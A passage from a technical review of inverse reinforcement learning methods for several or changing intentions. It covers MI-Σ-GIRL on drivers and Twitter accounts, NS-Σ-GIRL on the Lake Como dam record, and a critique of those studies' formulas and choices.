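A second comparison tested each driver's clone on recordings of the other drivers in the same group, and the clones often predicted those drivers' actions poorly. Likmeta and colleagues conclude that cloning overfits to one person's way of pursuing a reward that several people share. The result fits that explanation, but it would also fit if the group's members wanted different things. A clone that fails to predict another driver's actions might also still drive well by that driver's standards.

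#### Training new policies on the recovered rewards

Likmeta and colleagues used the simulator for a more direct check. For each group, they trained a new rule-based policy on the recovered reward and compared its return with those of the ten drivers under the same reward. Drivers from outside the group scored poorly in all four cases. In groups 1, 3 and 4, the trained policy scored highest and the group's members came close.

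This is better evidence than a small gradient, which only concerns slight changes to a driver's policy. For group 2, however, training failed and the new policy scored worst of all, so the check doesn't show how close the drivers in that group, half of the total, came to the best possible return.

### Fourteen Twitter accounts

Both papers also apply MI-Σ-GIRL to Twitter, where no simulator is available. The researchers selected 14 accounts and collected 468,304 tweets from November 2018 through January 2019, mostly from the 5,745 accounts that these users followed. In their model, a user sees one tweet at a time and decides whether to retweet it.

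The features are the popularity of a retweeted post, the number of retweets among the last ten tweets seen, and a measure of the time since the user's last retweet. With k = 3, the results were:

| Group | Accounts | Popularity | Number of retweets | Retweet time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The papers describe the first group as ordinary users who often retweet popular posts, and the second as people who don't use Twitter much. The third consists mostly of commercial accounts, including a bot, a company and two human resources managers. This group is the most convincing, because the algorithm had no information about who owned the accounts.

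The interpretations of the first two groups are less certain because of how the papers define retweet time. This value is 0 just after a retweet. If time is counted in tweets seen, it then drops to −0.9 and rises by 0.1 per tweet, passing 0 after ten. A positive weight can therefore favour either retweeting constantly or waiting a long time. This may be why the papers associate a weight of 0.44 with frequent retweeting and 0.65 with infrequent retweeting.

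Twitter data show what a user retweeted but not which posts the user read and ignored, so the researchers assumed that each user had a 1% chance of seeing any tweet from an account they followed. A different percentage, or another random draw at 1%, would change the record of ignored tweets and could change the weights.

The papers also differ on trajectory length, which is 10 tweets in the 2020 paper and 20 in the 2021 paper. Every weight is the same to two decimal places, so both papers probably report the same run and one of the lengths is a mistake.

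### What the user has to supply

Ramponi and colleagues describe k as the method's only hyperparameter, but the user must also choose the reward features and the form of the policy, and know which expert produced each trajectory.

More groups always fit the data at least as well as fewer, so the fit alone can't determine k. In the highway study, Likmeta and colleagues tried more than four groups and found that the new ones had almost the same weights as existing ones, which they treat as a sign that k is too large. Snoswell and colleagues suggest other options, including cross-validation and the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. They also suggest first running a clustering method that determines the number of groups automatically.

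Small groups also reduce the benefit of pooling. Craig and Judy are each alone in a group, so their weights come only from their own recordings, just as if the observer had run Σ-GIRL on each of them separately.

Reward features are harder to check than states, actions or policy. Likmeta and colleagues say that a poor choice of any of those three usually makes the clone predict badly, but a poor choice of reward features does not. They warn against features that can combine into a constant reward. For example, if one feature counted time in the right-hand lane and another counted time outside it, equal weights would give every policy the same return. In their experience, bad features usually lead to extreme results, with one feature getting all the weight. They recommend working closely with experts in the field.

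Craig's weight of 1.00 on the free-right feature is such a result. Likmeta and colleagues interpret it to mean that he cares only about moving right, but it could also arise because a driver who always moves right at once hardly ever incurs the free-right penalty. If he never incurred it, his total for that feature would be 0, the highest possible, and his driving would be optimal for the weights (1, 0, 0) whatever else he cared about. The feature's column in the estimated Jacobian would also be zero, so giving it all the weight would cancel the gradient exactly.

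Craig never moved left, which is some evidence for the simpler reading, provided that slow cars sometimes held him up. Before treating him as having a single concern, an observer could look for those moments in the recordings and check how often he incurred the penalty.

### Later methods for several intentions

Later work relaxes some of these requirements, usually by giving up the batch setting or the ability to pool people who behave differently.

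Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman (2022), in *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations*, consider intentions that lead to the same behaviour for part of the time. For example, a driver heading for any of three destinations takes the same road as far as the first exit. Some earlier methods reward an imitator partly for making its intention recognisable. This is impossible on the shared road, so even a perfect imitator receives less reward there, and the reduction grows with the logarithm of the number of intentions that share the road. Their method, EM-GAIL, evaluates the imitation of each intention separately, which they prove removes the reduction if training reaches its global optimum. EM-GAIL is model-free, but it is not a batch method because it learns by running new policies in the environment.

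Bighashdel and colleagues list both Milan papers among studies that simplify the problem by assuming intention labels are available. This is inaccurate, because MI-Σ-GIRL must infer each expert's intention.

Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need to choose k, the number of groups. As they note, the 2020 method typically needs this number and relies on handcrafted features combined linearly. Their method, CoMI-IRL, trains a neural network to place similar trajectories close together, finds groups among them and only then learns a reward for each group. It recovered the intended groups perfectly in three of five simulated robot tasks.

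In a fourth task, a two-jointed arm reached for one of six goals. CoMI-IRL found twelve groups because it split each goal by which way the elbow bent. Mone and colleagues consider this an advantage because a user can then choose how the arm should move. Someone who wants to know what the arm is trying to reach would be better served by a grouping like MI-Σ-GIRL's in the puddle test, which put agents with different routes together.

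The split also affected the rewards. On a scale where 0 means a perfect match with the true reward, the separate rewards scored 0.71 on average. A rival method set to find six groups scored 0.62. When Mone and colleagues combined the two rewards for each goal, the score improved to 0.54.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) separates individual preferences from rules that everyone must obey. Drivers may differ in how much they value speed, while the same speed limit applies to them all. The method, MOCI, uses EM to group trajectories by preference. It also marks an unvisited state as forbidden if doing so makes the recorded behaviour sufficiently more likely across the groups.

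Shah and colleagues do not discuss the 2020 paper. MOCI doesn't require labels showing who produced each trajectory, but the user must still choose k and provide a model of the environment. In small gridworlds where one traveller preferred grass and another preferred rocks, MOCI identified the water that neither could enter. It also marked some harmless squares as forbidden because neither traveller had crossed them. Allowing two groups instead of one raised the F1 score for detecting forbidden squares only slightly, from 0.89 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

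## Finding when one demonstrator's priorities changed

MI-Σ-GIRL assumes that each expert pursues one reward throughout the recordings. That is plausible for someone who drives in a simulator for half an hour, but less so for whoever operates a dam over 65 years. Likmeta and colleagues therefore developed NS-Σ-GIRL, a non-stationary version of Σ-GIRL that divides one expert's history into *regimes*, unbroken periods in which the expert pursues a single reward. Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues presented the method in a 2020 workshop paper, *Handling Non-Stationary Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with the dam on Lake Como in northern Italy as the test case. The full study followed in 2021.

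### Dividing a history into regimes

The user first splits the record into T trajectories, one per year at Lake Como, and chooses the number of regimes, k. The algorithm then has to find the k − 1 dates when the reward changed and the weights for each regime.

Likmeta and colleagues give two reasons against the alternative of treating each year as a separate expert and running MI-Σ-GIRL. Each "expert" would supply only one trajectory, so the reward estimates would probably be very noisy. The grouping would also ignore the order of the years, so it might put 1950, 1978 and 2004 together and the years between them in other groups.

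In NS-Σ-GIRL, each regime must be a run of consecutive years. The algorithm scores each set of weights by Σ-GIRL's likelihood. The likelihood of the whole history is the product of the yearly likelihoods, so its logarithm is a sum, and the algorithm can score each regime separately.

Let C(u, v) be the misfit of years u to v under the single reward that suits them best. Let F_j(v) be the lowest total misfit when the first v years form j regimes. Then

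F₁(v) = C(1, v)

F_j(v) = min over u < v of [ F_{j−1}(u) + C(u + 1, v) ]

Here u is the last year before the final regime begins. The algorithm tries every possible u and looks up the best division of the earlier years, which it has already worked out. This technique is called dynamic programming.

Suppose the best-fitting flood-control weights for four individual years are 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8, and the misfit of a shared weight is the sum of its squared differences from the yearly weights. With two regimes, the total misfit is 0.14 if the cut comes after the first year, 0.01 after the second and 0.21 after the third. The algorithm would therefore cut after the second year and estimate weights of 0.35 and 0.85. If the best-fitting weight for a fifth year were 0.35, MI-Σ-GIRL could group that year with the first two, while NS-Σ-GIRL would need a third regime, with weights estimated from that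 year alone.

A record of 65 years contains 2,145 possible intervals, counting single years, and scoring each one requires solving one IRL problem. There are 635,376 ways to cut the record into five regimes, but they all combine the same 2,145 scores. The chosen division is the best one only if the solver avoids local minima in every interval.

### Flood control and irrigation at Lake Como

Lake Como has a catchment of 4,552 square kilometres and drains through the Adda river, which feeds eight hydroelectric plants and irrigates 1,400 square kilometres of farmland. Farmers want the dam to store the snowmelt that arrives from May to July, because they need the water at the height of summer. But a full lake can flood the shore, especially at its lowest point, the city of Como. The operator's objectives are well known, but not their relative importance.

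Likmeta and colleagues used daily lake levels, inflows and releases from 1946 to 2010. They described each day by the lake level, the previous day's inflow, the current water demand and the releases of the two days before. Their clone draws each day's release from a Gaussian distribution whose mean is a linear function of these five numbers and whose variance is fixed at 1. The reward has three features:

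- *Water supply* concerns the daily shortfall between the release and the demand downstream.
- *Flood risk* is a penalty of up to 1 for releasing little water when the lake is high.
- *Drought risk* is a penalty of up to 1 for releasing a lot of water when the lake is low.

A single reward for the whole record had weights of 0.47 for flood risk, 0.34 for water supply and 0.19 for drought risk. As a check, Likmeta and colleagues compared the historical operation with a set of Pareto-optimal policies from earlier work. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The historical operation was close to this set, with very good flood control but large water shortages.

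This supports the assumption that the operator was competent and agrees with the emphasis on floods. However, the comparison covers only two of the three objectives and treats the 65 years as a whole. The weights are also hard to compare, because a water shortage can be any size while the other two penalties never exceed 1. Unless the researchers rescaled the shortage, a weight of 0.34 on a shortage of ten units counts for more than a weight of 0.47 on the worst possible flood penalty.

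### Five regimes and their explanations

With k = 5, NS-Σ-GIRL divided the record as follows. The weights of 0.20, 0.06 and 0.00 come from the rule that the weights sum to one.

| Years | Flood | Supply | Drought | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1949 | Favoured | – | – | The operator is learning to run a new dam |
| 1950–1959 | Favoured | – | – | The operator is still trying out policies |
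| 1960–1988 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.20 | The operator has settled on a stable policy |
| 1989–2002 | 0.94 | 0.06 with drought | 0.06 with supply | The record flood of 1987, followed by others |
| 2003–2010 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.59 | A drying climate, with extreme droughts in 2003, 2005 and 2006 |

Likmeta and colleagues plot the weights for the first two periods without giving figures, and describe them only as favouring flood control overall.

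To choose k, they looked for the "elbow" in a plot of the misfit, the point after which adding regimes reduces the misfit only slightly. The misfit dropped sharply from one regime to two and more slowly after that. They considered four or five regimes suitable and chose five because that division was easiest to interpret given what was known about the lake. They acknowledge that the plot alone could not determine k.

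The historical explanations count for less as evidence because the researchers knew about the floods and droughts when they chose the division, and a 65-year record contains enough such events that many other cuts would also have fallen near one. The main text reports no test of NS-Σ-GIRL on a simulated operator whose priorities change on known dates.

The dates do not fit the explanations especially well either. Likmeta and colleagues ask why the flood regime starts in 1989 when the flood was in 1987, which would suggest a change in 1988. The drought regime starts too early, in 2003, so it includes the months before that summer's drought, when the operator had nothing to react to yet. One could test the dates by moving each cut by a year or two and seeing how much the misfit rises, using scores the algorithm has already calculated. If the misfit barely changed, the exact dates would mean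 little.

No one operates a dam for 65 years, so some changes may also reflect new staff. A regime would then describe a particular operator's priorities rather than a shift in one person's priorities.

### Problems with the formulas

The weights of 0.94 and 0.00 resemble the extreme results that Likmeta and colleagues associate with bad features, and the features as printed have problems.

The supply feature is max(r − d, 0), where r is the release and d is the demand. It is positive when the operator releases more than farmers need and zero when they get less. Because the weights can't be negative, the feature would reward excess releases. A penalty for shortages would be −max(d − r, 0).

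As printed, the flood feature is 0 for releases above 5 and −((120 − r)/115)² for releases between 5 and 120, so the two cases overlap. The first case should probably apply above 120. If the code had used the printed definition, and releases seldom fell to 5, the feature would almost always be zero, and giving it all the weight would cancel the gradient in every period. That did not happen in 2003–2010, which suggests that at least this error is only in the printed text.

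The omission of the lake level from the printed flood and drought formulas could matter more. Without it, the weights may follow the amount of water in the lake instead of the operator's priorities. To see why, correct the overlap in the flood feature, leave out water supply, and take the drought feature as printed, which is −((r − 5)/495)² for releases between 5 and 500. If releases stay close to one value r, each policy parameter changes the two features in the same proportion. For releases between 5 and 120, the gradient is then zero when

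ω_flood (120 − r)/115² = ω_drought (r − 5)/495²

Above 120, the flood feature no longer varies, so it takes all the weight.

| Typical release | Flood weight | Drought weight |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 115 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 130 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

An operator who let through whatever flowed in would therefore seem to worry about droughts in dry years and floods in wet ones. The shift from 1989–2002 to 2003–2010 looks much like this. The calculation is a simplification, and it would not apply if the code made the penalties depend on the lake level. To test whether the weather could explain the shifts, one could simulate an operator with constant priorities, using the recorded inflows, and run NS-Σ-GIRL on the result. If it still placed cuts near 1989 and 2003, the weather would be enough to explain them.

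Another problem is that the printed misfit multiplies each interval's total by the interval's length, which doesn't follow from the product of yearly likelihoods. With this factor, adding regimes lowers the misfit sharply even if the demonstrator's priorities never changed. If every year fitted equally well, two regimes of similar length would roughly halve the misfit and three would cut it to about a third. The plot would then show a steep first drop followed by smaller ones, which is the pattern Likmeta and colleagues used to choose k.

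Likmeta and colleagues also do not explain in the main text how they estimated the covariance that Σ-GIRL needs. A single year provides only one trajectory. Pooling the years in an interval would help, but with five policy parameters and three features, the covariance is a 15 × 15 matrix. The four years of the first regime would give an estimate with a rank of 3 at most, which would need heavy correction. The paper directs readers to a code repository for the Lake Como data, and anyone who wants to use the weights should check the formulas there first.

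### An operator who is still learning

The explanation of the first two regimes conflicts with the method's main assumption. If the operator was trying out policies until 1959, those policies were probably not optimal, and the gradient for the true reward may not have been zero.

A different method is designed for this case. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that the reward stays the same while the policy improves. At each stage t, the learner changes the policy parameters in the direction that raises the return:

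θ_{t+1} = θ_t + α_t ∇ψ(θ_t) ω

Here α_t is the step size. The observer clones the policy at each stage, then looks for the weights and step sizes that best explain the changes between clones. If the step sizes are known, the weights have a closed-form solution.

The motorway driver moves into the free right-hand lane with probability p each second. Σ-GIRL would give her the weights (1/11, 10/11) for any p between 0 and 1. But if p rises from week to week, the new method can infer that the gradient is positive, so the free lane must have more than 1/11 of the weight. With only one parameter and an unknown step size, it can't determine how much more.

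In a gridworld with five kinds of region, Ramponi and colleagues recovered the weights from a single learning step when they had enough data to estimate the gradient well. They needed several steps when the estimates were noisier. The method also worked for learners that did not follow the gradient, including one using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action. It found useful rewards in two simulated robot tasks, though in one a new agent learned more slowly with the recovered reward.

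Learning can even make a reward easier to infer, because a beginner visits situations that an expert avoids. *Accounting for Human Learning When Inferring Human Preferences* reports small examples where observing a learner gives better results than observing someone whose policy is fixed. Applying such a method to 1946–1959 could test the "set-up" explanation, but it would be difficult because each stage needs its own clone and gradient estimate, and there are only 14 years of data.

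### Operators who react to bad years

Likmeta and colleagues find the dates of change first and look for causes afterwards. Mason, Giuliani and colleagues (2018), who also study reservoirs, start with a proposed cause. In *Identifying and Modeling Dynamic Preference Evolution in Multipurpose Water Resources Systems*, they propose that operators shift their priorities towards whichever objective has recently suffered. They attribute this to availability bias, the tendency to give too much weight to events that come easily to mind.

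Their model represents each objective as a virtual agent, and the agents periodically negotiate a compromise policy. After a flood, for example, the flood-control agent concedes less. In tests on a synthetic lake, the model captured how the operator's preferences changed after very wet and very dry periods.

Mason, Gazzotti and colleagues (2015), in *Modelling Tradeoffs Evolution in Multipurpose Water Systems Operation*, had already applied the negotiation approach to Lake Como itself, simulating 50 years of operation. They report that it reproduced the observed releases well and captured changes in the operator's aversion to risk. This makes it more believable that the operator reacted to the 1987 flood. The support is not fully independent, because Matteo Giuliani worked on both reservoir papers and on the 2021 study. The negotiation model can also be tested, because it specifies in advance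 which way priorities should move after a bad year.

A change in priorities is easier to interpret when it has a known external cause. Likmeta and colleagues cite earlier work by Emanuele Mason, who used a different IRL algorithm to study an Alpine hydropower reservoir as its electricity market moved from regulated to free prices.

Giuliani and Andrea Castelletti studied Lake Como again in *Integrating Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Direct Policy Search* (2024). They inferred the trade-off between flood control and water supply from the historical record, then optimised a new policy for that trade-off and simulated the reservoir under it. The simulation closely matched the observed behaviour of the lake.

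Training a policy on the recovered reward, as in the highway study, tests the reward more directly. A reward with the wrong sign or a missing variable would probably produce releases visibly different from those in the record. This test requires simulating the reservoir, so it is not model-free, but the basic water balance of a lake is simple, since tomorrow's storage is today's plus the inflow minus the release. Even if the policy matches the record, other rewards might reproduce it equally well.

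### Rewards that switch within a trajectory

NS-Σ-GIRL can change the reward only between years. Several later methods allow a change at every step. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) describes earlier approaches in which the reward varies smoothly or the chance of a switch depends only on the current intention. Its own method, PRISM, uses a small recurrent neural network to estimate the current intention from everything observed so far in the trajectory.

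In one test by Sheng and colleagues, an agent in a gridworld heads for a goal but becomes more likely to give up each time it meets a barrier, much as an operator might change course after repeated bad experiences. PRISM's estimates followed this hidden build-up of frustration, and it predicted unseen behaviour better than the alternatives. It recovered the intention to give up more accurately than a single-reward method, but its error on the goal-seeking intention was larger, at 2.40 against 2.06. This second result contradicts the paper's claim that PRISM recovered both intentions most accurately.

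Sheng and colleagues also studied ten thirsty mice in a maze with 127 locations. PRISM found three intentions, which they interpret as seeking water, going home and exploring. In recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control, it found four, including grasping and carrying.

The number of intentions was again partly a matter of judgement. On the robot data, the fit to unseen recordings kept improving up to six intentions, the most the researchers tried, but they reported four because with more the segments became too short to interpret. Testing on unseen recordings still gives some protection against overfitting, and the Lake Como study could have done something similar by leaving out some years from each regime.

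PRISM works offline, but it would not be a direct replacement at Lake Como because it requires a finite set of states and a known or estimated model of how one state leads to another. Like NS-Σ-GIRL, it needs the complete record before it starts. *Inferring Non-Stationary Human Preferences for Human-Agent Teams* describes a method for robots that must adapt to a human partner. The method maintains a range of plausible rewards and updates them from short windows of recent behaviour.
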